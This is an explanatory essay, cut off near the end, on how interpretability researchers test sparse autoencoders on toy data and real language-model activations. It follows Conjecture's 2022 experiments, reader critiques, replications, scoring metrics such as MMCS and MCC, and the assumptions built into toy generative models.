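# Validating interpretability methods: toy models and realistic data

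## What a test on a toy model can show

Interpretability researchers examine the internal numbers of a neural network to work out what it represents and how it computes its outputs. Their methods are hard to check. For example, a method for finding the concepts inside a language model returns a set of candidates, but nobody has the correct set to compare them with. Researchers therefore first try their methods on toy models, which are small constructed settings where they know the right answer because they put it there. A toy model can be a tiny network or just a formula that generates data. Success on a toy model is better evidence that a method will work on a language model if the toy data resemble the language model's internal numbers in the ways the method relies on. Most of the evidence about this resemblance concerns one method, the sparse autoencoder.

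### Features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer also contains a feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron in the MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons' outputs are the MLP activations. Researchers can record either kind of vector while the model processes ordinary text, and most of the methods at issue analyze these real activations.

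A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most work in the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this assumption requires only the map from features to activation vector to be linear, so the computation that detects French may still be complicated.

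MLP neurons in language models commonly respond to several unrelated properties. One feature per neuron would be simpler, and there is some reason to expect it in an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes special. The residual stream has no special axes, since rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The best-known explanation for neurons that respond to several properties is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular and some overlap.

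*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of how superposition causes errors. Three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and one of them is active with strength 1. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. It is 1 for the active feature and −1/2 for each of the other two, although neither is present. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU removes them here because they are negative, which makes the readout exact. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no readout of any kind can distinguish that input from an empty one. Superposition causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and more when many are active at once.

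### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would learn such an arrangement. Each of their artificial inputs x lists the strengths of n features. Every entry is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, with m entries, then reconstructs x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so researchers can read the geometry directly from the trained weights.

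The network in "Toy Models of Superposition" had m hidden dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the trained network represented the m most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, it represented more than m of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With two dimensions, it could arrange five features in a pentagon. These results showed that superposition, previously a hypothesis about neural networks, occurs in this toy model, but the paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

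Much of the later toy data doesn't come from a network. The researcher draws feature directions at random, switches features on and off by a formula, and adds up the directions of the active ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 directions uniformly from a sphere in 100 dimensions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) drew 16,384 in 768 dimensions and then pushed them slightly apart. These synthetic activations contain superposition in the sense that the directions overlap, but unlike in a trained network, the overlaps don't depend on what the features do. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it, whereas a random draw treats frequent and rare features alike. Two toy results about superposition may therefore involve rather different geometries,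 and a method that works on one may not work on the other.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition defeats the ordinary tools for finding directions in data. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few by assumption. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on activation vectors in order to find more. It has one layer of hidden units, its latents, and each latent has a direction. For an activation vector a, it computes

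z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, which turns a into a list z of latent activations, most of them zero if all goes well. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector as a sum of the columns of D, each weighted by the activity of its latent. These columns are the autoencoder's candidates for the feature directions. There are usually many more of them than dimensions; the ratio is the expansion factor, and values of 16 to 64 are typical. Training minimises

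‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared error falls as the vector is rebuilt more accurately. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss in proportion to total latent activity, scaled by a factor λ that the researcher sets. When there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents can rebuild the same vector, and the penalty favours the sparse ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also fixed the length of every direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking z to match.

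This loss doesn't include the true features, because nobody knows them. The method assumes that the sparsest description that fits the activations well is the one that uses the same features as the network.

Later versions mostly change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity:

- The L1 autoencoder uses the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking the activity of latents that ought to be on.
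- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only an average and some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives every latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and penalises the number of active latents.
- Matryoshka adds an order: the first block of latents has to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, then a larger block that contains it, and so on, which pushes common and general features towards the front.

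### Why a trained network has no answer key

Researchers do not know the true feature directions in a language model, or how many there are. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. To score an autoencoder on real activations, researchers therefore use substitutes for the true directions. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes one, which is to compare the learned directions with those of a larger autoencoder trained for the same purpose. Another is automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of what a latent responds to and a second pass checks how well the description predicts when the latent fires.

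Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative such substitutes are. They trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding either the directions or the firing patterns at random values, or letting the directions move only a little from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which measures whether a few latents suffice to detect a named concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The rest of each autoencoder was still trained, so this doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. Shi and colleagues also point to a stricter editing test, on a small circuit in GPT-2, where frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. But a score that random directions nearly match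 can't show that an autoencoder has found the right ones, so checking that requires data whose features are known.

### Scoring recovery when the answer is known

Two common scores, explained variance and L0, can be computed without knowing the true features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. On toy data, the target for L0 is the average number of true features active on one input.

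The other scores compare latents with features. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) comes from *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report by Conjecture, an AI safety company that was among the first to try the method on toy data. For each true feature, MMCS takes the cosine similarity with the latent closest in direction, then averages these values over all the features. Latents that aren't the closest to any feature don't affect the score. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) also averages cosines, but each latent can be matched to only one feature, and an algorithm picks the pairing with the highest total. Once latents are matched to features, F1 for firing ignores how well their directions line up and treats each latent as a detector for its feature. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires)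 and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. It has ten inputs and three features with perpendicular directions. Feature 1 is active alone on four inputs. Features 2 and 3 are active together on another four, and each is active alone on one of the remaining two. Active features always have strength 1. An autoencoder with three latents, P, Q and R, is applied to these inputs. P and Q are duplicates that both point along feature 1, and each supplies half of its strength whenever feature 1 is active. R points midway between features 2 and 3, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, and fires when either is active.

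R reconstructs the joint inputs perfectly. When only one of its two features is present, it returns half of each, which gives a squared error of 0.5. The average error over the ten inputs is 0.1 and the total variance is 0.74, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.1/0.74, or 0.86. R fires on six inputs, and feature 2 is present in five of them, so its F1 as a detector of feature 2 is 0.91. P and Q detect feature 1 perfectly.

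| Score | This autoencoder | A perfect one |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.86 | 1 |
| L0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| F1 for firing, mean over latents | 0.97 | 1 |
| MMCS | 0.80 | 1 |
| MCC | 0.57 | 1 |
| Features with a latent above cosine 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The autoencoder has found only one of the three features, although the first three rows make it look good, with exactly the right sparsity. MMCS is lenient because it counts R twice, once for feature 2 and once for feature 3. MCC matches R to only one of them and pairs the other with a duplicate latent, at a cosine of zero. The direction of the comparison also matters, as *Group-SAE* (2024) points out for comparisons between two autoencoders. Averaging the best cosine over latents instead of features would raise MMCS from 0.80 to 0.90, because both duplicates would then have a cosine of 1.

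*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of separately trained autoencoders and found that free and one-to-one matching mostly agreed. They differed when a latent's best partner was already taken. Papers also compute F1 differently. *SynthSAEBench* picks each latent's feature by direction, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) picks it by how closely the firing correlates. Scores for direction and for firing can also favour different autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, the two scores peak at different values of L0.

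The gap between reconstruction and recovery also appears outside contrived examples. Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders favourable settings: 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, and an L0 target of 20, the true average. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67, but for BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% on the same data. With a long tail of rare features, which is closer to what autoencoders show on language models, explained variance rose to 0.71 for all four types. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK's near-perfect result in the easier setting shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features. The fault therefore lay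 with the other three autoencoders or their training, and explained variance gave little sign of it.

### From toy data to real activations

A test on a toy model can show that a method works on data with a particular property, which the toy data have. The result is a reason to trust the method on a language model's activations only if those activations have that property too.

A toy experiment tests the first statement. The second is true by construction, because the researchers wrote the formula. The condition in the third is a claim about a language model, and no number of runs on toy data will test it. (A method might also succeed on real activations that lack A, by some other route, but the toy result would then be no evidence for it.)

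Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation vector of a language model is a sparse sum of unknown feature vectors. They cite toy experiments and a mathematical proof that an L1 penalty can recover the features behind data of that form, then train autoencoders on the language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The toy experiments are evidence that the penalty can recover features from sparse sums, but they don't test whether a language model's activations are sparse sums, which the paper assumes.

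It is also rarely clear what property A is. Toy data have several properties at once: features are linear, they fire at certain rates, there are a certain number per dimension, and their directions are random. A success shows that these properties together were sufficient, but not which of them were needed. Korznikov and colleagues criticize earlier toy tests, including Conjecture's, for having only about two features per dimension, when practitioners use expansion factors of 32 or more. Their own test used 32, and most of their autoencoders failed it. The studies differ in other ways, so the ratio may not be the cause, but the failures do show that success at one setting doesn't guarantee success at others. Property A also depends on the method and how it is trained. In the TopK result, the same data were sufficient for one type of autoencoder but not for three closely related types.

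Theory sometimes suggests which difference between toy and realistic data matters. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives, and confirms on synthetic data, that sparse autoencoders in general fail to recover all the features unless those features are extremely sparse. Whether this failure should be expected in language models therefore depends on how sparse their features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails where its assumptions hold by construction has little hope elsewhere. If they are right, a failure on toy data can generalize further than a success.

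Researchers can directly measure the length of a real model's activation vectors and how their variance spreads over dimensions. They can't directly measure the number of features, how strongly they are correlated or how much their directions overlap, because the model's true features are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to set these quantities in their own benchmark. Evidence about them has to come indirectly, from traces that different kinds of features would leave in the activations.

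## A method that recovered toy features and gave unclear results on MLP activations

An interim report that Conjecture published in December 2022 was an early attempt to use such traces. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained sparse autoencoders on toy data and recovered nearly all the true features. They then found three signs of this success that a researcher could check without knowing the features. When they trained the same kind of autoencoder on the MLP activations of a small language model, all three signs looked different. The team couldn't tell whether the toy data differed from the activations in some way that mattered or something had gone wrong in the training.

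### The toy data

The toy activations had 256 dimensions. The team drew 512 feature directions, twice the number of dimensions, uniformly from a sphere. About five features were active in each vector, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. There was no noise.

Features in a language model are unlikely to fire equally often or independently of one another, so the team tried to build unequal rates and correlations into the firing probabilities. They sampled 512 correlated numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix, then used the normal cumulative distribution to convert each to a value between 0 and 1. They multiplied these values by a factor that shrank exponentially from the first feature to the last, which made later features rarer. Finally, they rescaled the results so that five features would be active on average, and switched each feature on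 at random with its own probability.

A reader pointed out that this procedure correlates the features' probabilities of firing, not the firing itself. Given those probabilities, each feature fires independently of the others. Sharkey agreed. Firing would still be somewhat correlated across the dataset if the team drew new probabilities for every vector, but not if it drew them once for the whole dataset. The written description fits both readings, so it is unclear whether this toy dataset tested correlated features.

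The autoencoder was the L1 type, with a loss that took averages instead of sums:

(1/h)‖a − â‖² + (α/J)(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here h is the number of activation dimensions, J the number of latents and α the penalty coefficient. Dividing by J later caused problems.

With 512 latents, one for each true feature, the autoencoder recovered the features well for any α between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty it could rebuild the vectors accurately from the wrong directions, and with a stronger one too few latents fired. The number of latents mattered less. At α = 0.1, dictionaries (the sets of directions that autoencoders learn) with one to eight times as many directions as there were true features recovered almost all the features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because a researcher who doesn't know the true number could apparently overshoot it without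 much harm. The team had thought it plausible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the data but miss the features.

### Three signs to replace the answer key

When the true features are unknown, a researcher needs another way to choose α and the dictionary size. The team proposed using three signs, because if some property of real activations made one misleading, the other two might still indicate the right settings.

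The first was the number of dead latents, which are latents that no longer fire on any input. A latent that duplicates another or matches no feature adds to the L1 penalty without improving the reconstruction much, so training tends to stop it from firing. Once it fires on no input, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it, and it stays dead. Dead latents should therefore appear once the dictionary has more latents than features. On the toy data, they almost never appeared in dictionaries of the true size or smaller, unless the penalty was too strong. The largest dictionary without dead latents had 512 latents, and the strongest penalty at which it had none was α = 0.177. These settings were well inside the range where recovery was good.

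The second sign, which the team called loss stickiness, was that the final reconstruction error stayed roughly constant as α rose, then jumped. The sparsity term had a similar flat stretch, and recovery was high where the two stretches overlapped. The team offered little theory for this, but a plausible reason is that an autoencoder that has found the true features already describes each vector with few active latents. Raising the penalty therefore changes little until it is strong enough to switch off latents that the reconstruction needs. The team put the logarithms of both terms on a common scale and added them. The sum showed clearly where α became too high, but it was a poorer guide to dictionary size.

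The third sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The idea was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways and right in only one. The team measured agreement by MMCS, with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. Suppose there are G true features:

- If both dictionaries have G latents, both learn the true features and agree almost perfectly.
- If the smaller one has fewer than G, it learns blends of features, or only the common ones, and its directions have poor matches in the larger dictionary.
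- If only the larger one has more than G, its spare latents die or become duplicates. MMCS ignores them, so the score stays high.
- If both have more than G, the smaller dictionary has spare latents too. Their directions are more or less arbitrary and pull the average down.

Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has G latents, and on the toy data it did.

All three arguments depend on there being a definite set of G features to find. They also depend on training having run long enough, because spare latents take time to die and the directions in two dictionaries won't match if neither has finished learning them.

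### The same signs on a language model

The team took the real activations from a transformer it had trained on Wikipedia text. The model had six layers, 31 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 1,024 neurons in each MLP. The main results concern the second layer, which the team considered roughly representative. The largest dictionary had 102,400 latents, or 100 per MLP neuron.

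No latents died, even in that dictionary. Going by the toy data, this meant that the layer had more than 102,400 features. The team calculated that this would be over 400 for each dimension of the residual stream, but warned readers not to rely on the figure. The figure isn't absurd, since the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens and a space of 256 dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. But there was a reason to doubt it, because dead latents did appear in the first layer, in dictionaries of around 10,240 latents. The team couldn't explain why. One possibility it suggested was that it had undertrained the larger dictionaries, and that their spare latents would have died with more training.

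The loss was no easier to interpret. The point where α became too high was still visible, and there was a low, flat region at about 32,000 latents, but there were none of the peaks that accompanied good recovery on the toy data. The loss also dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents. That may mean little about features, because the space has 1,024 dimensions and an autoencoder with fewer latents can't span it.

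Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.14, so the dictionaries probably had something in common, but those of different sizes had mostly learned different directions. A faint band of higher agreement resembled the one on the toy data and might have continued beyond the largest dictionary size tested.

A researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which was working on the same method, commented on the report that the group had also seen this difference. Its loss curves had clear elbows on synthetic data, but it hadn't yet found any on real data. This makes it less likely that a bug in Conjecture's code fully explains the unclear results.

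The Conjecture team listed seven possible causes:

- The autoencoders may have been too small for the number of features in the model.
- Training may have stopped too early. The losses had roughly levelled off, but the directions might still have been moving.
- The model may have no consistent true features. A feature might be better described by a spread of directions than by a single one, which a toy dataset could imitate by jittering each direction.
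- Real activations may contain background noise, which a toy dataset could also include.
- The toy directions came from the whole sphere and had many negative entries, whereas MLP activations are usually positive.
- Two features per dimension may have been too little superposition.
- The firing statistics may have been wrong. The team had not varied the strength of the correlations, and the frequencies may have declined too slowly from common to rare features.

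Several of these suggest an experiment on toy data alone, and the team planned to change the toy data until its plots looked like the language model's. They wrote that finding the difference would "probably not be a major research effort".

### What readers objected to

The comments under the report focused on the toy data. Tom Lieberum, writing for his team, asked why Conjecture had chosen these assumptions and suggested that it look at the distribution of the MLP activations. Sharkey replied that he had avoided assumptions specific to MLPs because the method should in theory work on the residual stream as well. Lieberum objected that readers can't tell which assumption is at fault when the method fails unless the researchers state which distribution they are trying to approximate and why they believe it has a given property. He added that a toy model that better represented the true distribution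 would let researchers "confidently iterate on methods via the toy model".

Charlie Steiner thought that two features per dimension was too few. Lieberum's team agreed that this ratio was very favourable to the method. The team first argued that features at such a ratio would settle into opposite pairs and hardly interfere, but became less sure because Conjecture had drawn its directions at random instead of letting a network arrange them. Sharkey still conceded the main point, saying that he had not considered how much strong interference might matter and now thought it probably explained a lot of the mismatch. However, interference also depends on how many features are active at once and on the number of dimensions.

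Ryan Greenblatt asked about strength. In the toy data every feature had the same range, from 0 to 1, and he saw no particular reason why a network's features should. Sharkey answered that there was no principled reason for it. A small calculation shows why this could matter to an L1 autoencoder. Suppose that one latent has to reproduce a feature of strength s, and that the loss is the squared error plus λ times the latent's activity z:

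(s − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. Another commenter worked out the case s = 2 and λ = 1, where the best answer is 1.5 instead of 2. A strong feature thus loses a small part of its strength, while a weak enough one disappears. A researcher can find one penalty that suits all features when they have the same range, but perhaps not when some are ten times weaker than others.

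Greenblatt also asked why Conjecture had placed its features by hand when it could have trained a network to put them in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had done. He suggested that it would be even better to use a network that computes something with its features while they are in superposition. Sharkey replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are already spread out much like the arrangements that small trained networks learn, and that using them avoids training another large matrix. After reading the comments, he was less confident that this kept the data natural enough.

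A commenter also suggested, as a control, running the method on toy data that plainly lacked many features, such as points from a dozen Gaussian clusters, to see whether it would return features anyway. Sharkey was also curious but had no result to offer.

Lieberum's claim about confident iteration depends on a condition that is hard to check. Researchers can compare the toy and real activations directly, as he proposed, or compare how an autoencoder behaves on each dataset. Either comparison can expose a bad toy model, but a good match is weaker evidence, because similar plots might come from different sets of features or from two autoencoders that are undertrained to the same degree.

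### The 2023 update

In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented work from January and February 2023 in which the toy data and the language model gave much more similar plots than before for dead latents and for agreement between dictionaries. They dropped loss stickiness because they had decided that their way of combining the two losses was poor.

They had made several changes in the meantime:

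| | First report | Update |
|---|---|---|
| True features in the toy data | 512 | 512 |
| Dimensions of the toy data | 256 | 64 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 8 |
| Decline in feature frequency | exponential | power law |
| Width of the language model's residual stream | 256 | 16 |
| Neurons in each MLP | 1,024 | 64 |
| Layer examined | second | third |

Under an exponential decline, each feature is rarer than the one before it by the same factor. Under a power law, the frequencies fall steeply at first and then more slowly, leaving a long tail of features that still fire occasionally. This comparison mixes three of the seven candidate causes. The new toy data had more superposition and different firing statistics, so the change in the plots seems to support the critics. But the new language model was tiny, and an autoencoder on 64 dimensions is much easier to train than one on 1,024, so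 the closer match could equally have come from better training. The team leaned towards this second explanation and suspected that its earlier autoencoders had been severely undertrained.

The slides compare only the new toy data with the new, small model. Two other comparisons would have helped to separate the explanations. The first would compare the old toy data with the new model. If those plots had also matched, the changes to the toy data would have been unnecessary. The second would compare the new toy data with the old, larger model, without changing its training.

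In the update, Sharkey and colleagues also estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, roughly 600 of them easy to label. The labels they showed for a random sample of 31 latents included the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", the 9 in dates of the form 19xx, and Greek letters. They marked six of the 31 as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things. This suggests the autoencoder had found something real in most cases, but an easy label doesn't establish that the network uses the direction.

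### The replication

In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith replicated the language model experiment, after already repeating the one on toy data. They weren't part of the Conjecture team, though Sharkey and Braun commented on their draft and Sharkey later supervised the Pythia paper that grew out of this work. Their transformer was again very small, with six layers, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and 128 neurons in each MLP.

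They looked at the individual cosines behind the average agreement score. Lieberum's team had asked to see these cosines for the original report. The cosines fell into two groups. Some latents had a nearly identical partner in the larger dictionaries. The others had a best match with a cosine of about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give in 128 dimensions. Most latents were in the first group when the dictionary had 512 latents and in the second when it had 2,048, although the number of well-matched latents was higher with 2,048.

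A low average can therefore conceal a good deal of agreement. Conjecture's average of 0.4 could arise if every latent had matched at 0.4, which would mean the autoencoder had found nothing stable. It could also arise if a third of the latents had matched at 0.95 and the rest at the chance level of 0.14, which would mean the autoencoder had found a stable set of directions and had many latents left over.

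In the replication, agreement kept rising as training continued, as expected if the autoencoders were undertrained, but it rose so slowly that it was unclear whether the larger dictionaries would ever fully converge.

### A mistake in the penalty

The replication also cleared up an oddity in Conjecture's plots. Larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger values of α, and the boundary of the workable region formed a straight diagonal line. In the comments on the first report, Steiner wrote that he could see no reason for this, since adding useless latents to a dictionary shouldn't change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong. He asked whether the code was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere. Sharkey confirmed that the code averaged the L1 term over the latents and defended this as a practical choice.

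The consequence follows from the loss. Relative to the squared error, the penalty on one unit of activity is

λ = αh/J

and doubling the number of latents J halves it. To keep λ constant, a researcher has to double α as well, which produces the diagonal line. When Cunningham and Smith removed the division, the line became vertical and one penalty worked for a broad range of dictionary sizes.

In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly". If the number of true features is fixed, a bigger dictionary needs more total penalty, and averaging prevents that increase. He also called the language model results underwhelming, said he strongly suspected undertraining, and regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings.

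The division made the two sets of plots hard to compare. At the same α, the effective penalty in the largest language model dictionary was 50 times weaker than in a toy dictionary of the true size (α/100 against α/2). A weak penalty leaves spare latents alive, so it may partly explain the absence of dead latents, which had suggested an enormous number of features. The division can't explain the whole mismatch, because the toy experiments used it too and still recovered their features.

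### Later attempts on MLP activations

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 show how much the outcome depends on training. Cunningham and colleagues had most of their success on the residual stream. On MLP activations they found many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, but huge numbers of latents died, the opposite of Conjecture's problem. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for automated interpretability. Results were better in the early layers, and using separate encoder and decoder matrices instead of a single shared one kept more latents alive.

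If dead latents meant that a dictionary had more latents than there were features to learn, these results would imply more than 100 features per neuron in Conjecture's model and perhaps fewer than one in many layers of Pythia. The models do differ, but the gap more likely comes from the training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the number of dead latents appears to depend on the learning rate, the batch size, the amount of repetition in the data, the number of training steps and the optimiser. Dead latents are therefore a poor way to count features.

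Bricken and colleagues also had the clearest success on MLP activations. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, roughly 500 times more than the about 15 million per layer that Conjecture had stored. They summed the L1 penalty instead of averaging it, and periodically reset dead latents to point at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They found that training on more data made latents sharper and easier to interpret. When the autoencoder's output replaced the MLP activations, a dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

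It is harder to say whether the latents were true features. The team also trained autoencoders on activations from a transformer with randomly shuffled weights. These got a higher median score for automated interpretability than autoencoders trained on the real model, largely because many of their latents fired on just one particular token. In another test, a language model read each latent's description and judged which tokens the latent would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for the real model and 50%, the rate of guessing, for the shuffled one. The autoencoder never sees these effects in training, so the result is good evidence that the latents at least partly reflect something the model uses.

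This success shows that sparse autoencoders can work on MLP activations, which rules out the simplest pessimistic reading of Conjecture's result. It also counts against one of the seven candidate causes, because the method found interpretable directions even though the one-layer model's activations had passed through a ReLU and so were never negative. But like the 2023 update, the paper changed too much at once to identify the cause of the original mismatch. It used a shallower model with fewer neurons, far more data, a different penalty and a way of reviving dead latents.

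### Four explanations for a mismatch

When a method works on toy data but its results on a language model look different, there are at least four possible explanations, and there is some evidence for each in Conjecture's case.

The toy data may rest on wrong assumptions. If so, correcting them without changing the autoencoder or its training should make the toy results unclear in the same way as the results on MLP activations. The objections about interference, correlation and feature strength all concern the toy data's assumptions. They are plausible, but none of these experiments changed one assumption while holding the others fixed.

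The settings may be wrong for the new data. For example, because the penalty was averaged, a value of α that worked on a small toy dictionary was a much weaker penalty on a large one. Feature strengths could have a similar effect. If this explanation is right, a wide enough search over penalties and dictionary sizes will find settings at which the real plots look like the toy ones. The search takes a lot of compute, and its result can't be checked against the true features of a language model, because they aren't known.

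Sharkey favoured the explanation that the autoencoders had too little training, and it has the best support. The original autoencoders saw relatively few vectors, agreement rose with further training in the replication, and the most successful work used far more data. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first. In the toy data, five of 512 features were active at a time, so an average feature fired on about 1% of vectors, or roughly 150,000 times in a set of 15 million. A language model feature that fires on one token in a million would appear 15 times in a set of that size. Enough data for the toy features could therefore be far too little for a long tail of rare ones, so the apparent lack of training may result from a wrong assumption about how often features fire.

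Finally, the model may not have a single set of true features. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction worsened smoothly as they increased sparsity, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments. Bricken and colleagues saw features split as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one responded to text in base64, an encoding that writes data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One preferred letters, one preferred digits and one responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. These are all sensible descriptions at different levels of detail, so Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be no correct number of features to find. They also allowed that a true number may exist and that a smaller dictionary would still give a useful, coarser summary.

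If features keep splitting, dictionaries of different sizes wouldn't agree completely even with more training, and agreement might never peak at a "right" size. Adjusting the ratio or the frequencies in a toy dataset with a fixed list of 512 separate directions wouldn't reproduce this splitting. The toy data would need families of features with close directions and related meanings.

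## Writing down what the toy data assume

Before researchers can justify the assumptions behind a toy dataset, as Tom Lieberum asked Conjecture to do, they have to state them. One way is to write the toy data as a formula in which each assumption is a separate term or rule. Such a formula is a generative model, which anyone can use to generate the same kind of data.

### The generative model

Nearly all the toy data used to test sparse autoencoders fit one formula. With N features in D dimensions, an activation vector is

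a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_N f_N + b + e

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and cᵢ is the feature's strength on this input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The offset b is the same for every vector, and the noise e is different for each. Many toy datasets leave out b, e, or both.

The last two parts of the recipe are a rule for choosing the directions, applied once, and a rule for choosing the strengths, applied afresh for every vector. The second rule usually has two steps, deciding which features are on and then drawing a strength for each of those. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace this two-step rule to the older literature on dictionary learning, the general problem of finding the directions from the data. The standard version there is the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which a biased coin flip determines whether a feature is on and its strength is drawn from a normal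 distribution.

The formula also shows what happens when someone tries to read off one feature. The dot product of a with fᵢ is

cᵢ + Σ cⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ) + fᵢ · b + fᵢ · e

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the right answer and the sum is the interference. Since the strengths multiply the overlaps, interference depends on the rule for strengths as much as on the geometry.

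### Directions and sums

Giving each feature a single fixed direction rules out features that need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some language models place the days of the week and the months around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Two perpendicular directions can describe the circle, but their strengths are the cosine and sine of an angle, which are often negative and hardly ever zero, so neither behaves like a sparse feature. An autoencoder would more likely cover the circle with several latents, each responding to one arc. Whether the circle is a two-dimensional feature is disputed, because a network that compresses correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle.

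A feature whose direction varies from one input to the next doesn't fit either. Jittering the directions, as Conjecture suggested, would add this variation. Unlike the noise term e, jitter is present only when the feature is, and it grows with the feature's strength.

The plus signs also encode the assumption that a feature contributes the same vector whatever else is active. MLP activations can violate this assumption even if the MLP's inputs satisfy it. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, and its input rises by 1 when feature A is present and by 1 when feature B is present. Its output is 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both together. No fixed contributions from A and B can produce these outputs. The formula can still describe the neuron, but only with a third feature, "A and B", that is active exactly when both A and B are. An MLP layer may therefore have many more features than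 there are properties in its input, and some of these features will be strongly correlated by construction.

### How many, how often and how strong

A toy dataset has a fixed number of features, N, which rules out concepts that keep splitting into finer ones as the dictionary grows. It also has an average number of features active at once, the true L0. In most toy datasets, the number active varies only a little between vectors. In the simpler dataset of Korznikov and colleagues, each of the 3,200 features is on with probability 0.00625, independently of the others. The number active averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so nearly every vector has between 10 and 30 active features. By contrast, a model reading ordinary text might need a few features for a comma and a great many for a surname in a legal document. Toy datasets also assume that features are sparse, which excludes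 properties that always have some value, such as a token's position in the text.

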